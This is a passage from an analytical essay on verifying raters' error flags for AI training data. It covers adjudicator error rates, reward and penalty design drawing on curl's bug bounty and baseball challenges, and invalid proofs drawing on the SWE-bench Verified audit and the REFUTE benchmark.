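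The 88.1% figure depends on taking the consensus as the truth, and the three specialists who formed that consensus were the same ones whose original grades were judged against it. Three other specialists might have agreed on different grades. Some grades also changed because the specialists agreed on definitions where the boundaries between grades were unclear. A panel that settles such a question should write the answer down, so that checkers can apply it to later flags without calling the panel again.

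Krause and colleagues note that this kind of adjudication takes "significant time and resources", so they adjudicated only 3,737 images, which they used to choose their model's settings. They trained the model on about 1.7 million other images with ordinary grades. With the adjudicated images and other improvements, the model graded images about as well as individual specialists. A language model developer could similarly reserve expert panels for the outputs used to choose between models and accept less intensive checks on the rest.

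### Measuring the adjudicator's own errors

The examples above used guesses for v and u, the rates at which adjudicators accept valid and invalid demonstrations. A developer can measure these rates with known-truth items, which here are flags whose correct labels are already established. Some flags come with valid demonstrations of errors that the developer planted, and others come with invalid demonstrations against outputs that the developer knows to be sound. The share of valid demonstrations that an adjudicator accepts estimates v, and the share of invalid ones accepted estimates u.

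The test items must include both valid and invalid flags. In MDHJudgments, most sections contained errors according to the adjudicators, so someone who accepted every flag would have seemed to do well. The invalid flags should also be tempting, such as one that cites the list [1,2,2,2,3] when the user had asked for any position of x. The test items must also look like ordinary flags, or adjudicators will check them more carefully than the rest.

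Once the developer knows v and u, it can estimate how many flags were really valid. If adjudicators accept a share a of all flags, the share that are valid is

(a − u) / (v − u)

In the example with 70 flags, adjudicators accept about 31, or 44%. With v = 0.9 and u = 0.1, the formula estimates that 30 of the flags, or 43%, are valid. The totals nearly match because adjudicators reject three valid flags and accept four invalid ones, so their mistakes almost cancel out. The formula can't identify which flags they misjudged.

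A few known-truth items are not enough to estimate precisely how often a checker misses errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had one person check the labels of 200 images from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that AI systems tend to misclassify. The person could decide on 143 and judged 41% of those labels wrong. On known-truth items, the same person missed four of 14 wrong labels and never objected to a correct one. To correct for the misses, Guo divided 41% by 10/14 and got 57%. But because the correction relied on only 14 wrong labels, the 95% interval ran from 40% to 90%.

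A developer needs roughly 140 invalid flags to measure a u of about 10% to within five percentage points. At $4 each, checking them costs about $560 per checker, which is more than all the checking in the example with 100 outputs. For a project with 100,000 outputs, the expense is minor, even if the developer tests several checkers and adds a similar number of valid flags.

"Can't tell" verdicts need to be counted separately. If a developer drops the flags that checkers can't decide, the measured error rates will cover only the easy ones. Guo's annotator also checked 200 images from another collection, ImageNet-A, and could not decide on 60. Of the other 140 labels, 10% were wrong. The error rate across all 200 would be 7% if every undecided label were correct and 37% if every one were wrong.

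## Payments and penalties that discourage frivolous flags

Rejecting a frivolous flag keeps the label right, but the adjudicator still has to check the flag. In the example with 100 outputs, checking a flag cost about $6.10 on average. Ten flags filed on a hunch would cost the developer about $61, even if the adjudicator rejected them all. How many such flags raters file depends largely on what they stand to gain or lose by filing them.

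### When a flag pays

Let R be the reward for an accepted flag, L the penalty for a rejected one, c the cost of the rater's effort in writing the demonstration, and a the chance that the adjudicator accepts it. On average, the flag earns

aR − (1 − a)L − c

which is more than zero when

a > (L + c) / (R + L)

With a reward of $10, a penalty of $5 and effort valued at $1, the threshold is 6/15, or 40%. A rater who cares only about average earnings will file a flag only if its chance of success is above 40%. The same formula, with effort set to zero, gives the one-in-three threshold on Codeforces.

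| Reward | Penalty | Effort | Chance of acceptance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | none | $1 | 10% |
| $10 | none | $0.10 | 1% |
| $10 | $5 | $1 | 40% |
| $10 | $5 | $0.10 | 34% |
| $20 | $5 | $1 | 24% |

The rows with 10 cents of effort could describe a rater who has an AI tool write the demonstration. When writing takes so little effort, almost any flag is worth filing unless there is a penalty, in which case the lower effort changes the threshold for filing only a little.

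Raters can profit from baseless flags if adjudicators mistakenly accept enough of them. Suppose adjudicators accept 10% of invalid demonstrations and each flag costs the rater $1 to prepare. Without a penalty, a baseless flag breaks even at a reward of $10 and earns $1 on average at $20, so at the higher reward a rater could make money by flagging everything. To prevent this, the penalty for a rejected flag must exceed (uR − c)/(1 − u), where u is the share of invalid demonstrations that adjudicators accept, R is the reward, and c is the rater's cost per flag. At a $20 reward, this threshold is $1.11, but it rises to $7.14 if adjudicators accept 30% of invalid demonstrations.

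A penalty much larger than this mainly hurts honest raters. In the five-rater example, each rater flags 14 of every 100 outputs, and eight of those flags are honest mistakes. The adjudicator accepts about 44% of the flags. With a $10 reward and $1 of effort, an average flag earns $3.43 if there is no penalty and 64 cents if the penalty is $5. With a $10 penalty, it loses $2.14. These raters could protect themselves by filing only the flags they are most sure of, but they would then hold back some correct ones.

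The developer may well want to see those doubtful flags. Suppose a proven error is worth $50 to the developer after paying the reward. If each check costs $6.10, a flag is worth checking when it has at least a 14% chance of being valid, leaving aside the harm done by wrongly accepted flags. With the adjudicator from the example, a flag at that 14% minimum has a 21% chance of being accepted. A penalty of about $1.40 would set the rater's threshold at 21%, but the $5 penalty sets it much too high.

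### Raising the reward along with the penalty

Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993) derive the same threshold for lawsuits in *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*. They argue that courts should penalise plaintiffs who lose and award more to those who win. A penalty falls mostly on people with weak cases, because they lose more often, while a larger award goes mostly to people with strong ones.

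In their example, one plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning and another has an 80% chance. A trial costs each side $20,000. If the award is $100,000 and losing carries no penalty, both sue. If the award is $174,000 and the penalty is $46,000, the weaker plaintiff expects to gain nothing by suing, and one more dollar of penalty would make suing an expected loss. When only the stronger plaintiff sues, the defendant's average cost per injury stays at $75,000, so the deterrent against causing harm is as strong as before, but spending on trials falls by half.

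This suggests that a developer who introduces a penalty for raters should also raise their reward. A rater whose flags succeed 80% of the time earns an average of $7 per flag with a $10 reward and no penalty, but $6 with a $5 penalty. Raising the reward to $11.25 would restore the $7 average and still leave the threshold at 37%.

The analogy fails for the cases that people drop. Polinsky and Rubinfeld want to deter injurers, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which victims sue. But a developer wants to find errors, and if a rater who would have proved an error is discouraged, that error may go unreported.

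Charging people for the cost they cause isn't necessarily the right penalty either. If the losing plaintiff had to pay only the other side's legal costs, as under the British rule, the weaker plaintiff in the example would still sue. For raters, the equivalent charge of $6.10 would discourage too many flags, because it would raise the threshold to 44%.

Polinsky and Rubinfeld's logic implies that awards and penalties should be as high as possible. But they assume that people don't mind risk and, in the main argument, that people can pay any penalty. Neither assumption suits raters who live on their earnings.

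### curl's bounty

The open-source project curl, which makes software for transferring data over the internet, began offering large rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities in April 2019, with almost no penalties. It ran the scheme through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the scheme would stop on January 31, 2026. The scheme had paid over $100,000 and uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

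For most of that time, Stenberg considered it a great success. By October 2024, curl had received 477 reports. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described neither. The average reward was $1,220. In 2025 the share of real vulnerabilities fell below 5%, and by July about a fifth of all reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written reports.

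This is unsurprising given the formula. If a report takes 50 cents' worth of effort and there is no penalty, a $1,220 reward makes it worth sending even with only about a one in 2,400 chance of earning the reward.

A team of seven checked the reports, and most of them worked on curl only part-time. According to daniel.haxx.se, each report took three or four of them perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. At the low end, that is an hour and a half of work per report. At that rate, the team would have spent about eight and a half hours on other reports for every real vulnerability when 15% of reports were real, and about 28 hours when 5% were. Obvious rubbish took only minutes to dismiss, so the main burden was long, plausible reports that were wrong.

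A fine might not have stopped all of these reports. Many of the reporters seemed to believe they were helping, because an AI tool had misled them. The formula uses the rater's own estimate of the chance of acceptance, so a penalty can't deter someone who is wrongly certain until they have lost money a few times.

Money also doesn't fully explain the flood of reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the other projects' report volumes had mostly stayed flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the cause but doesn't know why curl was affected more than the others.

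### What happened when the rewards stopped

The number of reports dropped sharply at first, then climbed past its old level. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) on daniel.haxx.se says that in April slop was no longer a problem, 15% to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. These figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities per month as in 2025.

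The end of the rewards may not be the only reason the reports got better, because other things changed as well. AI tools improved, and almost every report now showed signs of their use. The project also moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub in February and back to HackerOne in March, which may have discouraged some people from submitting reports for a while.

The better reports were still exhausting. When Stenberg wrote *The pressure* on daniel.haxx.se, curl was receiving more than one a day, and he was spending almost all his working days on them. The project then refused all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, which Stenberg (2026) presented in *curl summer of bliss* as a holiday for the maintainers. In his *Daniel's week* message of October 24, Stenberg (2026) recounts that about ten reports a day arrived over one weekend that month and the days that followed.

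Many of the new reports were correct but hardly mattered. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains of AI models that try strange combinations of options, which nobody is likely to use, until something unexpected happens. Penalties for rejected reports wouldn't deter these reports, because they would pass the check. The curl project decided to handle vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public from October 26 so that outsiders could share the work, though Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the total amount of work.

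AI raters might cause the same trouble with much more ordinary findings. A long response nearly always contains something that a determined rater can prove wrong, such as a date that is off by a day. The developer therefore has to specify which errors earn a reward before raters start looking.

### Fines and deposits

A fine works only if the developer can collect it. The developer can easily deduct $5 from next week's pay when the rater has a contract and a history of earnings, but that threat won't deter someone who opened an account yesterday and will abandon it tomorrow.

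A refundable deposit solves that problem. If the rater puts down $5 and gets it back only when the adjudicator accepts the flag, the threshold is still 40%, but the developer already holds the money. But raters then need cash before they can object to anything. A rater with 14 flags waiting for a verdict would have $70 tied up, which may be more than a day's pay where wages are low. The developer might then lose raters with rare languages or local knowledge for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

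Stenberg considered charging curl's reporters a fee, and one version would have refunded it for a proper report. He decided against it because handling international payments, refunds and complaints would create work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings. The extra work is a weaker objection for a developer that already pays its raters.

Fines and deposits both deter cautious people more than the formula suggests. Suppose a rater minds losing a dollar twice as much as they enjoy gaining one. The $5 penalty then feels like $10, and the rater needs a 55% chance of acceptance before flagging instead of 40%. A reckless rater, or one who overestimates their own ability, will keep flagging. So whether a fine deters a flag depends on the rater's temperament and savings as well as the flag's quality.

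Charging nothing for the first few rejections in each batch of work can soften this. In the example, an honest rater has about eight rejections per 100 outputs. A fine that starts at the thirteenth would rarely apply to that rater but would soon apply to someone who flags everything. New accounts would need a smaller allowance, because otherwise people could keep opening accounts to get more free rejections.

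### A limited number of challenges

Major League Baseball tried another kind of limit in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. The batter, catcher or pitcher can now challenge the call immediately, and a camera system decides. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with none left gets one more for each extra inning.

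Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season and won 54% of them, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The overall rate is far above the 15% success rate of curl's better years, but the two aren't directly comparable because a baseball player disputes a decision with only two possible answers.

A limit like this works as a penalty without money. In the formula, L becomes the value of the challenge that the team would lose. That value is high early in the game, since a worse call may come later. By the end an unused challenge is worthless, so players should be more willing to make challenges they are less likely to win. They do this in practice, winning 61% of challenges in the first three innings and 40% in the ninth.

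In Baseball Reference's figures up to June, ninth-inning teams with two challenges left won 36% of the challenges they made, while those with one left won 46%. A team with two can lose one and still have another. The teams may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the formula.

If challenge allowances expired at the end of a shift, raters would spend their leftover challenges on weak flags, and the adjudicator would face a burst of them just before each shift ended. Letting raters carry unused challenges over, or paying them a few dollars for each one, would give them a reason not to waste them.

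The number of challenges also has to fit the work. If a developer gave each rater in the example two challenges for 100 outputs, the average rater would lose both after three or four flags, about a quarter of the way through the batch, unless they became much choosier. After that, they couldn't report even obvious errors. Restoring a challenge after several accepted flags, or allowing extra flags for a deposit, would avoid this.

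Limits on challenges make some people too cautious. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times without challenging a call, and has said he would consider it in the World Series. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) notes that the fear of losing a challenge holds some players back, especially early in a game. Since baseball teams share their allowance, a poor judge also uses up everyone else's chances. Andy Pages had won only 11 of 25 challenges during the season, and the Dodgers' manager barred him from challenging after a failed attempt in the playoffs. Raters should have separate allowances, so that one person's failed flags don't stop four others from flagging errors.

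A small allowance of challenges has one advantage over a fine in that it limits rich and poor raters equally. It also gives them a reason to save their challenges for errors that matter. Walt Weiss, who manages the Atlanta Braves, told his players that they had to be surer of a challenge when less was at stake.

### Reputation thresholds

A developer can also restrict raters whose earlier flags mostly failed. Careful raters lose nothing over a single failed flag, so this should deter them less than a fine would, and it affects raters who habitually make frivolous flags the most.

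Revoking raters' right to file because too few of their flags are accepted works only with a fairly long record. Suppose raters must get at least three of their first ten flags accepted to keep that right. A rater from the example, with a 44% acceptance rate, would fail this test 11% of the time through bad luck. Someone who files only baseless flags, 10% of which are accepted, would pass 7% of the time. A shorter test is less accurate. Requiring at least one of the first five flags to be accepted would exclude about 5% of the honest raters but let through 41% of those who file only baseless flags.

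Reputation scores did little to discourage bad reports to curl. HackerOne lowers a reporter's score when a project closes a report as "not applicable", but as Stenberg points out on daniel.haxx.se, a new user can open another account the next week. The score also gave reporters a reason to argue that curl should close their failed reports as "informative", which carries no penalty. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg also required people to declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people opened new accounts, but public shaming helped somewhat.

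A developer that knows who its raters are can stop them from escaping a bad record by opening new accounts. On an open crowdsourcing site, it could require a minimum account age or limit how many flags a new account can file, two features Stenberg wanted in a reporting system. Both slow down honest newcomers, though a cap of a few flags a day would rarely affect them.

Raters can also protect a high acceptance rate by avoiding difficult outputs, or raise it by flagging easy errors such as misspelled names. The rate is more informative if the developer compares raters only on similar work.

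### Flat pay with audits

If raters earn the same whatever they report, they gain nothing from a frivolous flag and have to spend effort writing it. Flat pay also suits cautious raters and raters with little money, because their income no longer depends on the adjudicator. But a careful rater earns no more than one who approves everything at a glance, so the developer has to look for missed errors as well as false flags.

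Random audits are a weak way to catch raters who approve outputs without looking. Suppose an expert rechecks one in 20 approvals and finds every error in them. Since 20% of outputs are flawed, a rater who approves everything will be caught missing an error on 1% of outputs. An honest rater who notices only 30% of errors will be caught on 0.7%. Firing people after one missed error would therefore punish honest and lazy raters almost equally. The difference becomes clear over 50 audited outputs that are flawed, where the honest rater will have found about 15 errors and the lazy one none. But at one audit in 20, a rater has to judge about 5,000 outputs before experts have rechecked 50 flawed ones.

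### Bonuses on known-truth items

A developer can gather the same evidence faster by mixing outputs whose errors it already knows into the ordinary work and paying raters a bonus for each of those errors they prove. If raters can't tell which outputs carry a bonus, they have to examine them all.

These bonuses also avoid the adjudicator's mistakes, because the developer already knows the answers to the known-truth items. A baseless flag on a sound item fails, however persuasive the demonstration looks. The developer can reduce the bonus for such flags and leave the rater's basic pay unchanged.

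A bonus for finding known errors depends too much on luck when there are few of them. If 100 outputs include five known errors, a rater who notices 30% of errors has a 17% chance of finding none of them and earning no bonus. With 20 known errors, the chance is below 0.1%. A developer could spread the 20 errors over several weeks and pay the bonus monthly.

The developer's labels also have to be right, because a rater who finds a real flaw in an item labeled sound would receive a deduction instead of a reward. The later recheck of SWE-bench suggests that this could happen often. Raters therefore need a way to dispute the label, with a larger reward if they win. If the planted errors are all easy, bonuses can also lead raters to look only for easy errors.

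### Paying for the search

Rewards for accepted flags rarely cover the time spent looking. In the example, a rater finds a real error in 6% of outputs, and the adjudicator accepts 90% of those flags. A $10 reward therefore averages about 54 cents per output, which covers just over a minute of searching at $30 an hour. Finding the list [1,2,2,2,3] could easily take longer, and most outputs contain no error.

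The University of Bern's *ERROR* (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays investigators to look for mistakes in scientific papers. It has 250,000 Swiss francs for the four years to January 2028. Investigators receive a base rate plus an amount that depends on how serious the project judges their findings to be. Authors have to agree to the check, and they also receive money if their work holds up. ERROR chooses its investigators, so it needs fines less than a programme open to anyone.

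The first completed review shows why the base rate matters. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the psychologist Russell Poldrack checked part of a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel and found only minor errors, none of which changed the paper's results. A scheme that paid only for serious errors would have given him little for careful work. Wessel then had his trainees recheck everything, and they found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones while rechecking.

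Poldrack and Wessel disagreed about whether journals could find people to look for bugs in papers before publication. Poldrack thought it would be hard because reviewers are already difficult to find. Wessel suggested that a researcher earning $58,000 a year could be persuaded to look for a bug in a paper for $1,000, which is about 36 hours' pay. Poldrack agreed that strong enough incentives could work.

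The figures from ERROR, curl and baseball don't compare similar people working with and without a penalty, and none come from raters of AI outputs, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many honest flags a $5 fine would suppress. To find out, the developer could randomly assign raters to different payment schemes, give them all the same items with known correct answers, and count the errors they prove and the false flags they file.

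### Duplicate flags and collusion

When several raters prove the same error, someone has to decide who gets the reward. Paying only the first encourages raters to hurry. It is also unfair to the others, and fining them for duplicates would be worse, because raters who work separately can't know that another rater has already flagged the error.

Paying every successful rater the full $10 reward encourages cheating. One rater can find the failing list and send it to the other four, so the developer pays $50 for a single discovery. If all successful raters share one $10 reward, the group gains nothing by passing the list around.

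Splitting the reward also directs money mainly to errors that a majority vote would have missed, because a rater who alone notices an error keeps the whole $10, while five who prove an obvious one get $2 each. But splitting lowers the average reward for a successful flag. If each of five raters has a 27% chance of proving a given error, one who succeeds can expect about $5.87. With the $5 penalty, the chance of success needed to make flagging worthwhile rises from 40% to 55%, so a developer who splits rewards should increase them or reduce the penalty.

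Some flags never receive a verdict, because the adjudicator stops at the first accepted one. The developer can give duplicates the verdict of the flag they match. For the rest, it could pay each rater their average per flag, so that their place in the queue doesn't affect their pay.

Collusion between a rater and an adjudicator is more dangerous because it corrupts the labels as well as wasting money. A false flag that costs $1 to write and earns $10 leaves $9 for the two to share. Assigning flags to adjudicators at random and hiding names makes collusion harder. Planting false flags on known-truth items can expose an adjudicator who accepts bad demonstrations, but only if the flags appear to come from the suspected partner.

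Raters who write their own prompts, as they did for *Llama 2*, can also keep asking for something the model reliably gets wrong and collect a reward each time. Each flag would be valid, and the first few might be useful. Limiting rewards for the same kind of error would make later flags pay less than the first.

### Pay that rises with severity

Paying more for serious errors encourages raters to look for those instead of misspelled names, but it also encourages them to exaggerate. The curl project paid about $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high. Reporters usually rated their findings several levels more severe than the security team did, and settling the rating could take a lot of argument. Of the first 73 confirmed vulnerabilities, only three were high severity and none were critical, the top level. LWN attributes the habit of labelling every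 report critical to the hope of a reward.

Researchers may keep overstating the problems they report even after payments end. Months after the rewards ended, Stenberg wrote that it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now rules out rewards, so his reporters must have had other reasons to overstate problems, such as wanting credit for an important discovery or sincerely overrating their own work.

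The simplest protection is to base pay on the adjudicator's view of severity and never ask for the rater's. If the developer needs the rater's estimate to decide which flags to check first, it can make exaggeration costly. Suppose a proven error pays $5 if the rater called it minor. If the rater called it serious, it pays $10 when the adjudicator agrees and nothing when the adjudicator finds it minor. Raters then expect to earn more by calling an error serious only if they think there is more than a 50% chance that the adjudicator will agree. This rule is hard on a rater who proves an error but misjudges its severity, so a developer might prefer to pay $2 in that case. The threshold would then fall to 37.5%, and raters would exaggerate a little more often.

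## When the submitted proof is itself wrong

Penalties for failed flags work only if adjudicators notice invalid demonstrations, which are submitted proofs that do not show what the rater claims. The rater may believe such a proof, and it often includes a test that really fails.

### Six bad proofs against a correct search

The repaired binary search correctly returns the first occurrence of x. A rater could still submit any of these tests against it.

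| Flaw in the proof | The rater's test | What happens | Why it proves nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal input | `find([3,1,2], 3)`, expecting 0 | Returns -1 | The task specifies a sorted list |
| Contradicts the request | `find([1,3,5], 4)`, expecting an exception | Returns -1 | The user asked for -1 when x is absent |
| Wrong expected output | `find([1,1,1,2,2], 2)`, expecting 2 | Returns 3 | The rater miscounted |
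| Faulty reference solution | `find([1,2,2,2,3], 2)`, expecting 3, the answer from the rater's own program | Returns 1 | The rater's program finds the last occurrence |
| Fails on one machine only | A list of a billion numbers | Runs out of memory | The rater's laptop fails while building the list, before the search starts |
| Unstated requirement | `first_index([1,2,3], 2)`, expecting 1 | Error: no such function | The user never asked for that name |

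The rater who expects an exception may be used to Python's built-in `index` method, which raises one when the value is absent. The rater with the faulty reference solution wrote a loop but forgot to make it stop at the first match. An adjudicator could easily miss this mistake if the demonstration shows only the loop's output, 3.

Quotations can mislead in similar ways. Suppose a response says that a drug did not reduce deaths in a trial, and a rater quotes "the drug reduced deaths by a third" from the trial's report but leaves out the start of the sentence, "In mice". A rater can also accurately quote an outdated source, such as a 1995 encyclopedia that lists nine planets. A program that searches the source for the quoted words will find them in both cases.

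Some factual disputes cannot be settled by any agreed method. Partly for this reason, *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) limited its test of AI-written counterexamples to programming problems.

### Why a failing test looks conclusive

The automatic check described earlier can confirm that a test fails, but not that the output is wrong. It would accept five of the six proofs in the table. It would reject the other, the billion-number list, only if the developer's machine had enough memory. An adjudicator with forty flags still to check may then accept a proof without rereading the request, because the computer has just reproduced the failure.

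*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well tests support claims about patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. One method it covers, RGT, generated tests for 257 patches that people had labelled correct. The tests produced 16 objections. Ten exposed real mistakes in the labels and six were false alarms, so an adjudicator who accepted every failing test would have been wrong about more than a third of them. Some of the false alarms came from inputs that broke the program's rules, and others from quirks in the reference patches.

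It can also be hard to tell whether a failure matters. PatchDiff, another method in the review, looks for inputs on which an AI system's patch and the original developer's patch behave differently. It found such differences for 260 of 877 patches that had passed their tests. Of the 77 patches then inspected by hand, 22 were judged incorrect and four correct, while the other 51 could not be decided. A difference in behavior is a good reason to investigate a patch, but fewer than a third of the inspected patches were clearly wrong.

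### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench's tests work like proofs of error written in advance. If an AI system's patch fails one, the benchmark counts the patch as wrong, and nobody checks whether the test was fair. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a failing patch "proves nothing on its own", because the test may have rejected a correct patch.

Three developers screened every task in SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked every issue that any one of them flagged. This is close to the verified-flag rule, applied to tasks instead of AI outputs.

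| Main flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests demand implementation details that the description doesn't state | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4% of the tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. But that figure includes tasks with other flaws, so 54.3% is a safer figure for the share whose tests require too much.

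In a task from the project pylint, the tests depend on a function name that the user's request never mentions. The user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made the change added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that reads type hints correctly but has no function with that name fails the tests, just as the repaired search fails a test that calls `first_index`.

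A task from sympy, a mathematics library, shows how tests can cover more than the request. The sympy function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17. The original developer fixed this and two other reported issues, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task describes only the missing zero. OpenAI's models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the rest.

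An adjudicator would find it harder to reject the sympy tests than the pylint ones. The sympy tests check useful behaviour that the project's maintainers wanted, and they are wrong only because this user did not ask for it.

Unfair tests can also reward the wrong things. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the notes for a later version of the software. If adjudicators accept proofs based on unstated requirements, a reward model may likewise learn to favour responses that happen to match the raters' assumptions.

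### How far the audit's result extends

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, and an unfair test is one reason a model might struggle. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Selecting for difficulty can have a large effect. Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 AI systems solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems solved.

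The audit still shows that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, because the 82 flawed tasks would make up that share even if the other 362 were perfect. That is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be flawed. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gave 10%.

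Brand and Denain deliberately judged tasks strictly, so a looser standard probably doesn't explain Epoch's lower estimate. They counted one task as flawed because its description mentioned a failure with negative hours while its tests also checked negative minutes. OpenAI had at least six people look at each task, which may have turned up flaws that fewer reviewers would miss. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark "Flawed", although it still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%.

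Aggarwal and Hu tried to find out how many correct patches such tests reject. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on the tasks their judges had flagged, then retested 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed. Some of the patches that passed may still be wrong, since looser tests also let bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failed patches passed.

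### Bug reports that were not about bugs

People who file bug reports are claiming that a program is wrong. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, examined 7,401 reports from five open-source Java projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs did not lead to a correction of faulty code. Instead, the developers had added a feature, improved something that already worked, updated the documentation or reorganised the code.

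In one case, a user of the web server Tomcat complained that it ignored a setting called `compressableMimeTypes`. The developers resolved the report by correcting the spelling in the documentation. The user could show a real failure, but had taken the expected result from documentation that was wrong.

The 33.8% roughly corresponds to the share of accepted flags that were not really about errors, rather than the share of all bug reports that were baseless, because Herzig and colleagues studied only reports that the projects had marked as fixed and so left out everything the developers had rejected. Even so, it is probably too high. The researchers counted a request to bring a feature into line with its specification as an improvement, but under the verified-flag rule, a rater who proved that mismatch would have proved an error.

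Sorting the reports took an average of four minutes per inspection, including time to read the discussion and sometimes the code change. The researchers still disagreed on 340 of the 3,093 reports they both classified.

### AI-written counterexamples

More recent evidence comes from REFUTE, a benchmark that Sinha and colleagues built from 324 incorrect programs submitted to Codeforces. For each one, an AI model has to supply an input that makes the program fail. As on Codeforces, a validator program checks that the input is legal, and a correct solution supplies the right output.

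With ordinary prompting, the best models of early 2025 broke fewer than 9% of the programs, although their contest ratings suggested they could solve almost half of the problems themselves. So spotting a subtle error can be harder than writing a correct answer.

In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues told the models to write a slow but simple solution and try random inputs until its output differed from the faulty program's. On average, 35% of attempts ended with an invalid counterexample. The simple solution was wrong in 86% of those cases, and the input broke the rules in the other 14%.

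Every program in REFUTE contained a real error, so a valid counterexample always existed. If a program were correct, any difference between the two outputs would come from a mistake in the proof. Raters who use AI tools to write their proofs could produce many faulty ones without realising it.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates on a similar task. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs it attacked and GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%. The programs were different and the models had more help, so these figures don't directly measure progress since REFUTE. CodeHacker also takes the correct output from a verified solution instead of the attacking model, which removes the main source of invalid counterexamples in the REFUTE experiment. Expert programmers inspected 600 of its counterexamples and found them all valid.

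### Checking the input

For the binary search, an input validator only has to check that no element is larger than the next. This rejects [3,1,2].

A small mistake in the validator can make it reject a valid proof. If it requires each element to be smaller than the next, it rejects [1,2,2,2,3], the list that proved the original response wrong. Shi and colleagues therefore test validators with illegal inputs that should fail and unusual legal ones that should pass. Human experts had to repair fewer than 5% of the validators and related checking programs, mostly for difficult problems.

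Without a validator, illegal inputs can be common. Shi and colleagues found that only 71% of the test inputs in CodeContests, a widely used collection of programming problems, obeyed the problems' rules, as did 82% of those in another collection, TACO. Removing illegal inputs from a third collection reduced the share of wrong programs that the tests caught from 82.18% to 82.08%, apparently because a few wrong programs had failed only on illegal inputs. Those programs had been correctly labeled wrong, but the adjudicator should still reject an illegal input as proof, because the same input could cause a correct program to be labeled wrong.

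Letting raters run the validator before they submit would save everyone time. Two DeepSeek models produced 45 and 36 illegal inputs without feedback from running code, and none when Sinha and colleagues let them run code and see the results.

A validator doesn't check the expected output, which is usually the harder part. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programs with formal specifications, notes that people can easily review the limits on inputs but struggle to judge by inspection whether a specification gives the right output for every input. The binary search validator stops only one of the six bad proofs in the table, the unsorted list.

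### Citing the requirement

A developer can require raters to quote the exact words that the output violates. The rater who expects an exception would then have to find a passage that supports this, and would probably notice the instruction to return -1. The rater who calls `first_index` and anyone who relied on the pylint test would have nothing to quote.

But people leave many requirements unstated because they seem obvious. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, in which a patch had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original tests used only passwords stored as text. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password stored as a number, and 25 AI-written patches failed because they did not convert the number to text, which the other program requires. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not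 mention numeric passwords. They count the patches as wrong, which seems reasonable, but a strict rule about quoting the request would reject the added test as proof.

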